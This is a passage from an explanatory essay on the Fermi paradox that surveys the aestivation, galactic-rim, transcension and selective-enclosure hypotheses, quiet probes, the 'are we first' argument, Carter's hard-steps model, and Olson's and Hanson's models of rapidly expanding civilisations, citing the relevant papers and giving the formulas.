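| The coldest the background will get | 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K | 3.9 × 10<sup>52</sup> |

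Reversible computers could avoid most erasures. They keep their intermediate results and then run backwards to clear them, which in principle takes no energy. But heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the error requires an erasure. Even the best computer will therefore run out of energy eventually, and a mind that wants to do as much computing as possible has a reason to do it at low temperatures, where each erasure can take less energy.

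### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation, a faint glow left over from the Big Bang, cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations have already gathered their resources and are waiting for the universe to get colder before using them. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

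The temperature won't fall to zero, because the accelerating expansion produces extremely faint radiation. The background should cool to the temperature of that radiation in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can now. At that rate, converting the Earth's mass to energy would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would today.

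Nobody could get the full benefit, since a computer's own heat would warm it. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from a single erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin more realistic, which would still allow about 270 million times as much computation. A mind that runs on hardware could switch itself off and experience the whole wait as an instant.

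The hypothesis depends on six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They can coordinate their own members.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. An aestivating civilisation is almost invisible.

A sleeping civilisation could lose everything to a latecomer, so it would leave machines on guard. These would stop invaders, young civilisations and its own impatient members from using up the resources, for example by banning the launch of self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. This would keep a whole region quiet. The guards would use very little energy and could last for ages by maintaining spare copies of themselves. Since we exist, any such guards evidently haven't prevented every young civilisation from arising.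 Sandberg and colleagues accept that the guards would have to limit our technology at some point or bring us into the arrangement.

If anyone is guarding the resources here, they have let the stars burn. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this loses little, because a star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its whole life. A civilisation that could turn any kind of matter into energy could still use the rest.

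That is a good answer for a mind content with most of a galaxy, but an unbounded consumer would want the rest too. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.07 per cent of the mass equals the mass of 70 million stars. A Dyson swarm could also recover the energy used to build it within days. An unbounded consumer would leave starlight uncollected only if it could not store the energy.

The expansion of the universe causes much larger losses by carrying other galaxies out of reach. A mind that wanted to gather as much matter as possible in one place would have to start early. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could in principle multiply the mass of its home supercluster about 2,700 times, but would use up more than 90 per cent of the reachable matter in doing so. This would turn a large part of whole galaxies into radiation, and astronomers have not observed anything like this.

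Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators near us either place little value on matter outside their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind if their domain breaks up into isolated pieces. Only the second kind could be unbounded consumers, since the first don't much value extra matter, but they would still have to leave the starlight unused.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis gets the physics of computation wrong. They accept Landauer's limit but point out that the background's temperature matters only if a computer puts its heat into the background, and it could put the heat somewhere else.

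Suppose a civilisation has a hot block at temperature T<sub>1</sub> and a cold block at T<sub>2</sub>, each with heat capacity C. An engine running between them can power the erasing, while the cold block absorbs the entropy from the erased bits. This works until the blocks reach the same temperature. By then, an ideal engine has erased

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × ln[(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/(4T<sub>1</sub>T<sub>2</sub>)]

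bits. The background's temperature isn't in the formula, so the civilisation can erase just as many bits today as in a trillion years.

Erasing errors uses up negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, no matter when it is used. The present universe is full of negentropy because so much of its matter is hotter or colder than the matter around it. Bennett and colleagues think the aestivation argument wrongly treats a civilisation's energy store as able to supply work but not to absorb entropy.

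Waiting does help once those differences are gone. Suppose that everything the civilisation controls has settled at one temperature T<sub>R</sub>, and that only the background, at temperature T, is colder. The number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × [T<sub>R</sub>/T − 1 − ln(T<sub>R</sub>/T)]

When T is far below T<sub>R</sub>, this is nearly proportional to 1/T, so a background ten times colder allows about ten times as many erasures. But the civilisation has to wait for the whole drop. If it used each small fall in temperature as it happened, it would gain almost nothing after the first round, because halving the steps doubles their number but quarters the gain from each.

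Even at that stage, a civilisation could put off the wait if it found more matter. It could build a large insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside and use that as its cold block. It could later remove the entropy from a closed box, which it could not do from open space. It should therefore wait only after it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every difference in temperature. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take as much matter as possible, even cold, inert matter.

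So aestivation is at best a strategy for the very distant future, and Bennett and colleagues doubt that even this would hold in a more realistic model of the expanding universe. It doesn't explain the present sky, because a civilisation that controlled all the matter within reach would have to stop that matter from wasting heat on the background, as shining stars do.

Bennett and colleagues end with a stranger possibility, that a civilisation able to produce dark matter has stored most of the universe's mass in that form and kept a few stars shining as public art. Dark matter, the unidentified material that makes up most of the matter in the universe, would suit storage because it gains very little entropy over time. There is no evidence for this idea, and a civilisation that wanted unlimited resources would store those stars too.

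### Cold computing at the galactic rim

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that civilisations move somewhere colder instead of waiting for the universe to cool. An object drifting between the stars gets nearly all its warmth from starlight. Far outside the main disc, the starlight it absorbs falls with the square of its distance R from the galactic centre, while the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Its temperature therefore falls as 1/√R, and the computation it can do per joule rises as √R. Quadrupling its distance doubles its efficiency, until the object is nearly as cold as the background radiation.

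They expect advanced civilisations to migrate to the rim of the Milky Way, where supernovae are also less of a danger, and to stop where matter becomes too scarce. Such civilisations would be compact and efficient, like the city-states Ćirković later described, and hard to detect from Earth.

Moving from a 10-kelvin gas cloud to the 2.7 kelvin of the cosmic background would improve efficiency less than fourfold, which is small compared with the gain claimed for aestivation. Cold computers are also slow. A computer at 3 kelvin can erase 100 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin, but with the same surface area it radiates only a hundred-millionth as much heat, so it erases bits a millionth as fast.

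Greater efficiency also isn't a reason to use less. A mind that gets four times as much computation from each joule loses four times as much computation when a joule of starlight escapes. Ćirković and Bradbury themselves call fusion in stars "appallingly inefficient" by the standards of such civilisations, partly because most of the energy it has released has already left the galaxy. A civilisation that saw stars this way and always wanted more energy should try to put them out.

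They avoid this conclusion by also assuming that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that a mind gains nothing by scattering pieces of itself across the galaxy. These assumptions would explain the untouched stars just as well if the galaxy were equally warm everywhere.

### Transcension

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that a universal process guides all advanced civilisations out of ordinary space and into "inner space". This means ever denser, smaller and more efficient computing, which eventually leads to something like a black hole, according to the definition quoted in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (Messerly, 2016).

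A denser computer is smaller, so signals between its parts arrive sooner. A large black hole would also be a good place to get rid of heat. Sandberg and colleagues mention that the biggest ones are far colder than today's background radiation, so a mind beside one might get much of the benefit of a colder universe without having to wait for one.

Smart compares a civilisation's growth to the development of a living thing, in which chance affects the details but genetically identical twins still turn out much alike. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures", which should be very rare. He expects signs of immature civilisations at most, such as brief broadcasts or a little engineering in small parts of a few galaxies.

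But twins develop alike because they have the same genes, and civilisations on different planets may share only the laws of physics. Those laws may favour dense computers, but a civilisation that had one could still use more energy to run it for longer, or more matter to build a second. An unbounded consumer that moved into a black hole would still have strong reason to take the neighbouring stars. Ivliev adds that his case for backups applies even to a civilisation absorbed in its own computing.

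### Enclosing only the faint stars

A heavy user of energy might try to hide its waste heat. Lacki (2018), in *Sunscreen*, lists several ways, including running the machines at temperatures that infrared searches don't cover, beaming the heat away from us, releasing it as neutrinos or dropping it into black holes. None of these would replace the missing starlight. Astronomers can estimate how bright a spiral galaxy should be from how fast its stars move. Lacki reports that searches for galaxies fainter than expected put the share with galaxy-wide civilisations below one in 1,000.

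Lacki then asks how much light would go missing if the builders enclosed only the fainter stars. Bright stars would be harder to enclose because, at a given temperature, the area of a swarm has to grow in proportion to the star's luminosity. A star 1,000 times as bright as the Sun needs 1,000 times as much area, but if it is a red giant, it may have no more mass than the Sun and no more material around it. Yet most of a galaxy's light comes from these bright stars.

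| The builders enclose every star fainter than | Share of the galaxy's starlight that still escapes |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 80–99.9% |
| 10 Suns | 64–99.7% |
| 100 Suns | 41–98% |
| 1,000 Suns | 16–92% |

The lowest figures are for galaxies that no longer form stars and so have no bright young ones. If all the stars as bright as the Sun or fainter were enclosed, a galaxy would keep nearly its normal colours. Even in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, the Hubble Space Telescope's most thorough survey would not reveal the change. Once the enclosed stars include those more than about 30 times as bright as the Sun, the colours become unnatural. Old galaxies turn too red, while galaxies that still form stars turn as blue as quasars but stay much dimmer.

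Faint stars also far outnumber bright ones and last far longer. Curtis and colleagues think this makes them the natural choice for a steady supply of energy. A civilisation could therefore use most of the stars in a spiral galaxy without our noticing. Hiding would be harder in an old elliptical galaxy, where stars fainter than the Sun supply up to a fifth of the light. If the civilisation's machines there ran at around room temperature, Curtis and colleagues' method would probably detect their waste heat.

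Selective enclosure is the most plausible way for a very large civilisation to escape notice, but it doesn't suit an unbounded consumer, which would have to leave at least 80 per cent of the light unused. A shortage of material would hardly explain leaving the bright stars unenclosed, because with the thin film that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, the collectors around a star 1,000 times as bright as the Sun would have about the mass of Mercury. Selective enclosure could hide a mind that takes the easiest energy and then stops, or one that hasn't yet reached the bright stars.

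### Ivliev's quiet expansion filter

Expanders would be much harder to see if they did not want starlight. Ivliev, who rejected Popov's suggestion that rational AI would call off expansion, argues in his June 2026 preprint that such AI would make expansion quiet. He considers civilisations with a space industry that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from biological beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from having such an industry.

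Such a civilisation could send out Ivliev's 10-kilogram backup probes, which could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years if they didn't stop for long. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. The senders would still be able to stop the copying. The probes would hibernate for long periods, rarely transmit and leave living worlds alone.

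These probes leave the stars burning because their senders want backups and scientific observations, which take very little energy. Ivliev says that such motives don't require continuous growth. His proposal shows how a civilisation could occupy a galaxy without being seen from far away, but that civilisation would not consume resources without limit.

He takes the absence of known artefacts as evidence that no old civilisation with this kind of industry arose close enough to reach us. He recognises that the probes might be very sparse, that we might have missed them, or that some universal ethical rule might forbid them. He prefers the explanation that nobody sent any, because it doesn't require every civilisation to be secretive or restrained. The "filter" in his title is the difficulty of building a stable space industry.

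The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because astronomers have hardly looked for objects so small. Suppose that searches to date had a 1 per cent chance of finding a suitcase-sized probe if one were in the Solar System. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that one was here should lower that estimate only to 49.7 per cent after the searches found nothing. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits, where a probe could survive for a long time, and says that finding nothing there would test his proposal more directly.

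## Are we the first?

Ivliev thinks the most likely reason no probes are here is that nobody ever sent any. If no civilisation has ever expanded either, we don't need a theory of why expanding civilisations stop or how they hide. Ours may be the first civilisation able to expand, at least in our part of the universe.

Being first means only that no expander arose early enough and near enough to have reached us by now. There may be older civilisations that never left home, and expanders still on their way. Others may also come after us. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, calculate that the Earth formed before at least 92 per cent of the Earth-like planets the universe will ever have. Even if ours is the first civilisation, they would expect about a dozen in total, provided that the Earth is a typical place for one to arise.

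The farther expanders can travel, the rarer they must be. If M Earth-like planets are within range of us, and each had a chance p of producing an expander in time, the chance that none did is about e<sup>−Mp</sup>, which is one-half when p = 0.69/M. Behroozi and Peeples estimate that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, give or take a factor of ten. The table assumes that each other galaxy has as many, and uses Armstrong and Sandberg's counts of the galaxies from which travellers could have arrived.

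| Where expanders could have come from | Earth-like planets in range | Chance per planet that gives even odds of no arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1,000 light-years | 10<sup>5</sup> | 1 in 140,000 |
| The Milky Way | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 263,000 galaxies (half the speed of light, a billion years ago) | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 388 million galaxies (99% of the speed of light, five billion years ago) | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 in 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

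The last row is too demanding, because travellers from distant galaxies would have had to set out long ago, when their planets were young. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives a mean age of 7 to 8 billion years for rocky planets in the nearby universe today. The mean age of all the rocky planets whose light is reaching us now, most of them very far away, was only 1.7 billion years when the light left.

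Our existence may not limit how rare civilisations can be, because the universe may be far larger than the part we can see. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, count about 10<sup>18</sup> habitable Earths near enough and early enough for their light to have reached us, a few 10<sup>17</sup> of them older than ours. From our existence, they infer that a habitable world has at least a few chances in 10<sup>18</sup> of ever hosting a civilisation. But in a large enough universe, a civilisation will arise somewhere even if the odds are much worse than that, and its members will always find themselves on the planet where it arose.

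### Older Earths

The main objection to the "first" reply is that the Earth formed late. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars have made gradually since the Big Bang. Where these elements are very abundant, giant planets often end up close to their stars, and Lineweaver assumed that they destroy any Earths on the way in. His paper *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* combines both effects with the history of star formation and finds that 74 ± 9 per cent of Earth-like planets are older than the Earth. The average head start is about 1.8 billion years, and a companion paper, *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation*, gives about 6.4 billion years for the oldest of these planets.

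Behroozi and Peeples got a similar figure, 80 per cent, from later data. They point out that this figure partly reflects how quickly we evolved. If humans had taken 50 billion years to appear, many more planets would have formed in the meantime, and we would have concluded that Earth was one of the early ones.

The Milky Way should therefore have roughly 750 million Earth-like planets older than ours. If one in 1,000 of them produced an expander, we are certainly not the first. But if the chance is one in a trillion, the expected number of earlier expanders is 0.00075, and a few billion extra years hardly change that. We can't infer from the planets' ages how likely the steps from dead matter to intelligence are.

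### "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox"

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence seems paradoxical only because people are too sure of their guesses about those steps. They work with the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R<sub>∗</sub> × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

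R<sub>∗</sub> is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor and multiply them.

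A toy example shows how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>.

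If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but Sandberg and colleagues found that the galaxy is empty 21.45 per cent of the time. Half of all draws give an expected number below about nine, but a few very crowded galaxies keep the average high. If all nine factors were close to 0.2, for example, there would be about 51,000 civilisations. Someone who knew only the ranges should not be very surprised by an empty galaxy.

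Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation, drawing each factor at random from the estimates that other researchers had published. The average N was 53 million, but there was a 30 per cent chance that N was below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. There was a 10 per cent chance that N was below 10<sup>−10</sup>, which would make us alone in the observable universe.

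They also chose their own range for each factor, which raised those chances to 52 and 38 per cent. Finally, they used Bayes' rule to update these figures on various kinds of evidence that nobody is there.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
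| No galaxy-wide civilisation in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy permanently if they have time. Anyone who doubts premises 1 to 3 can't use the 99.6 per cent figure to defend the "first" reply.

We could also be alone now without being the first, because N counts only the civilisations that exist at one time. If N is 0.5 and each civilisation lasts 1,000 years, five million of them have existed over 10 billion years, and any one could have launched an expander. The 38 per cent figure is less affected by this problem, because when N is below 10<sup>−10</sup>, fewer than 0.01 civilisations would have existed in the galaxy's whole history, even if each lasted only 100 years.

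### How much comes from the prior?

Most of that 38 per cent comes from one assumption about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over orders of magnitude. It is centred on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This alone implies a 34 per cent chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in 10<sup>20</sup>, roughly the number of Earth-like planets in the observable universe. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, that chance would be 0.003 per cent.

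They chose such a wide range because life might have begun through a random search among possible molecules. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a little uncertainty about the size makes the waiting time enormously uncertain. For example, a moderate-sized protein would need more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Evolution could not speed up chemistry before life began, but there may have been other shortcuts, and nobody knows how likely they were.

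Their result changes little if the typical rate at which life arises is made 10 billion times higher. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published estimate, they find a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. But the result depends heavily on the width of the range for life's origin, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. They make a good case against being sure that the galaxy is crowded, but give much weaker grounds for thinking that it is empty.

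### Carter's hard steps

The timing of evolution on Earth provides some evidence that doesn't depend on how life began. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. Evolution and nuclear fusion have little to do with each other, so he saw no reason for their timescales to be so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and intelligence probably appears late on the few where it evolves at all. Carter thought the second explanation was better.

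His model assumes that evolution has to complete n hard steps in order. Step i happens at an average rate λ<sub>i</sub>, so the expected wait for it is 1/λ<sub>i</sub>. Because the steps are hard, the chance that any one of them happens within time t is only about λ<sub>i</sub>t. Only one of the n! possible orders is the right one, so the chance of completing them all is

P(t) ≈ λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × t<sup>n</sup>/n!

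With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies a planet's chance of completing them all by 64, so 98 per cent of the planets that succeed do so in the second half of that time. A planet 1.8 billion years older than the Earth would have only about 7.5 times the Earth's chance, even if it had stayed habitable throughout, so the extra age would make little difference if the Earth's chance was one in a trillion.

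Hanson, Martin and colleagues note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that biologists have used the same model for cancer since the 1950s. A cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the risk of cancer rises as a power of age, as the model predicts.

The model also predicts that successful planets have, on average, 1/(n + 1) of their habitable time left. Carter believed Earth would remain habitable for billions of years, so he proposed only one or two hard steps. More recent climate models give complex life about another billion years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that this implies about four hard steps, while the short wait before life first appeared implies about twelve. They use six as a middle estimate.

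We can know the number of steps without knowing how hard they were. Suppose an Earth-like planet has 5.2 billion years to complete six steps. If each step takes 55 billion years on average, about one planet in a billion succeeds, and we could easily be the first in the Milky Way. If each takes 20 billion years, the galaxy has had hundreds of civilisations, though every step still counts as hard.

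### What the dates show

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard the steps were. They considered four transitions: the origin of life (about 3.8 billion years ago), complex cells (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and human intelligence (roughly the present). For the average waiting time of each transition, they began with a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10<sup>19</sup> years. They then updated on the dates, allowing for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which all four transitions happened in time.

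| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 71% | 11% |

The dates are strong evidence against fast transitions, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. But, as in Hanson's example of the five locks, they don't show whether a transition is slow or extremely slow. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends on the prior's upper limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. In a version with three transitions, they would have to lower the limit to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that more than a tenth of such planets produce intelligence. They consider a limit that low unreasonable.

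The result also depends on whether our existence counts as evidence, which is disputed. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, under which we should give more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. On that assumption, the same model favours fast transitions and common intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject it partly because it would also make us practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, without any astronomical evidence.

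### Were the steps hard at all?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level. The Earth has therefore reliably had enough oxygen for humans only for about the last 9 per cent of its history. Once there was enough, intelligence might have evolved fairly quickly.

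They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. Complex cells turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part over a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once. But the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, did much the same thing independently around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

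Once a step in the history of life has happened, its effects can also prevent it from happening again. The first microbes to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any later rivals before they could establish themselves. The oxygen these first microbes released also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the point about oxygen. When they allowed the last two transitions to happen only after oxygen levels had risen, fast transitions became more probable. But over 60 per cent of the probability was still on rates at which intelligence has less than one chance in a trillion of arising. That result again depends largely on their prior, which allows extremely long waits, so it doesn't refute Mills and colleagues.

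Mills and colleagues show that late arrival is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seemed, but they don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. They also don't show that the steps were easy, since a step that happened soon after it became possible could still have been a fluke.

They also have to explain why oxygen took so much of the Earth's habitable lifetime to build up. Planets may change over billions of years for ordinary geological reasons, such as the slow cooling of their interiors. That would make the match with the Sun's lifetime less surprising than Carter thought. But if most planets never accumulate enough oxygen, the hard step is geological instead of biological, and we could still be the first.

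If Mills and colleagues are right that oxygen usually builds up in time, many of the 750 million older Earths should have produced civilisations before ours. We would then need one of the other replies to explain why no expander has arrived.

### What life elsewhere would change

Life on Mars would be strong evidence that life begins easily only if it had begun there independently. Rocks travel between Mars and Earth and could have carried microbes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars would share an ancestor with ours, in which case we would still know of only one origin. Microbes with an unrelated genetic system would indicate a second origin, and two origins around one star would practically rule out the extremely long waiting times for life that the researchers' prior allows.

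Independent life would also remove the main support for the high probabilities in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". Setting the fraction of habitable planets with life to 1, and keeping the other ranges, cuts the chance that N is below 1 from 52 per cent to about 10 per cent. It also removes any chance that we are alone in the observable universe, since even the lowest values of the other six factors give one civilisation for every 100,000 galaxies. The "first" reply would then have to rely on later steps, such as complex cells or intelligence, being much less likely than their ranges allow. Martian microbes would not quite justify setting the fraction to 1, because Sandberg and colleagues count only life that can evolve complex forms.

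Planets around other stars are a better test, because they are so far away that any life there probably doesn't share an ancestor with life on Earth. Mills and colleagues describe what astronomers should find in these planets' atmospheres. If life rarely begins, signs of it will be rare. If life is common but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets will resemble the early Earth and few will have oxygen. If no step is hard, oxygen should be common on planets old enough to have accumulated it.

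Finding oxygen made by life would count against the idea that we are the first more than finding simple microbes would, because it would suggest that several steps are easy. In the example with six steps of 55 billion years each, removing two of them raises the expected number of civilisations in the Milky Way from about one to about 3,000. Astronomers would first have to rule out other sources of oxygen, such as sunlight splitting water vapour.

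Finding no life elsewhere would do much less to support the reply that we are first. If astronomers could reliably detect life on 100 Earth-like planets and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such planets have life. The Milky Way could still have 30 million planets with life.

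## Do expanders explain why we see none of them?

If expanders use up the planets in every region they occupy, no new civilisation can evolve there. Any civilisation that evolves on its own will therefore find its home untouched, even if expanders have already filled half the universe. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in some situations.

The selection effect explains why no expander is here. It can also explain why we see none in the distance, but only if expanders travel nearly as fast as light.

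### A short warning

Suppose an expander sets out from a galaxy a billion light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and visibly changes each galaxy it reaches. Light from the first changes takes a billion years to get here. The settlement front takes 1/0.9 times as long, or about 1.11 billion years, so we would have about 110 million years' warning. For a front that starts D light-years away and moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, the warning in years is

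D × (1/v − 1)

This ignores the expansion of the universe, which matters more over larger distances.

A species could do a lot in 110 million years, but that is less than 1 per cent of the age of the universe, so few civilisations would arise between the arrival of the expanders' light and the arrival of their front. Most would arise before the light reached them, and none could arise after the front had passed.

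The warning could be even shorter if the probes took 10 million years to make visible changes to a galaxy. A front travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light from a billion light-years away would then reach us at about the same time as the first visible sign of it.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the idea to Daniel Varga, who suggested it in a 2008 comment on Aaronson's blog.

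### Olson's bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, built a model of the whole universe on similar lines. He compared expanders to the bubbles that form when a substance changes phase, as water does when it boils. Bubbles appear at random places and grow until they have filled everything. In his later and simpler versions, the share of the universe that expanders have not yet reached is

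g = exp(−αv<sup>3</sup>s)

Here α is the rate at which expanders appear, and v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. s is a sum over the regions from which light could have reached us, with more weight given to times when civilisations were more likely to arise. The product αv<sup>3</sup>s is the average number of expanders that would have reached a given place by now, and g is the chance that none has. Speed is cubed because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius.

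Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, used this to calculate the chance that a civilisation in an untouched galaxy can see at least one expander. If expanders have taken a share h of the universe, the chance is

1 − (1 − h)<sup>1/v³ − 1</sup>

The table applies this formula to a universe half taken by expanders. The third column shows how many expanders would already be here, out of those that started close enough and early enough for their light to have reached us.

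| Speed of the front, as a share of light speed | Warning from a billion light-years away | Share that would already be here | Chance of seeing one if half the universe is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 12.5% | 99% |
| 75% | 330 million years | 42% | 61% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 73% | 23% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 97% | 2% |

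So if expanders move at half the speed of light, an empty sky is strong evidence that they haven't taken half the universe, but if they move at 99 per cent of light speed, it is hardly evidence at all.

Any expanders we could see would probably be far away but would cover a large area of sky. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) considered 81 scenarios and found that in nearly all the plausible ones, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation is at a cosmological distance. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015), Olson calculated that the nearest visible region would typically cover about 1 per cent of the sky, roughly 2,000 times the area of the full Moon. He suggested looking for such regions with narrow but very deep surveys in many directions. Surveys of nearby galaxies could miss them.

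The model can't predict how many expanders there are without a value for α, which is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The date at which humans arose helps to limit α. If expanders were very common, they would have filled the universe long ago, and nearly all independently evolved civilisations would have arisen before then, which would make us extraordinarily late. Olson suggested an upper limit for α at which expanders have taken about 63 per cent of all galaxies and humans are among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilisations to arise in an untouched galaxy.

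Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, used the selection effect without a cosmological model. He proposed that the first life to achieve interstellar travel destroys all its competitors, probably without noticing, as builders destroy an anthill. He concluded from our survival that we are the first and will probably do the same to everyone else. But our survival would imply only that we are first in our own region, so our descendants might one day meet older expanders from elsewhere.

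### Why humans might be early

Hanson and colleagues went further than Olson or Berezin by arguing that we have evidence that expanders exist, because humans seem to have arrived very early in the history of the universe.

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last roughly 2,000 times as long. Under the hard-steps model with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations, unless there are very few hard steps.

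If expanders will soon fill the universe, no civilisation will be able to evolve independently a trillion years from now. Only early civilisations could then find themselves in an empty galaxy, and we would not be unusual among them.

### Three numbers

Hanson and colleagues call their expanders "grabby" civilisations. These all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent others like them from arising there, and never die out on their own. Hanson and colleagues estimate each of the model's three adjustable numbers from something we can observe.

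The first is the power n. The chance that a grabby civilisation has arisen in a region by time t grows as t<sup>n</sup>, so a larger n means more of them appear late and close together. They base n on their estimate of about six hard steps and consider values from 3 to 12 plausible.

They also need to know how often grabby civilisations appear, so they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations arise. They argue that our date is informative even if we never become grabby, just as someone on a strange planet who judges that she could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, even if she never jumps. For n of at least 3, they think this method gives the rate to within roughly a factor of two.

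Hanson and colleagues estimate the last number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If such civilisations expanded slowly, we would see the huge regions they occupied in our sky. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our observations very badly, and the researchers conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

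They then run simulations:

1. The computer scatters 100 million possible starting points through space, with dates that follow the power law.
2. Beginning with the earliest, it deletes every starting point that an earlier civilisation would already have reached.
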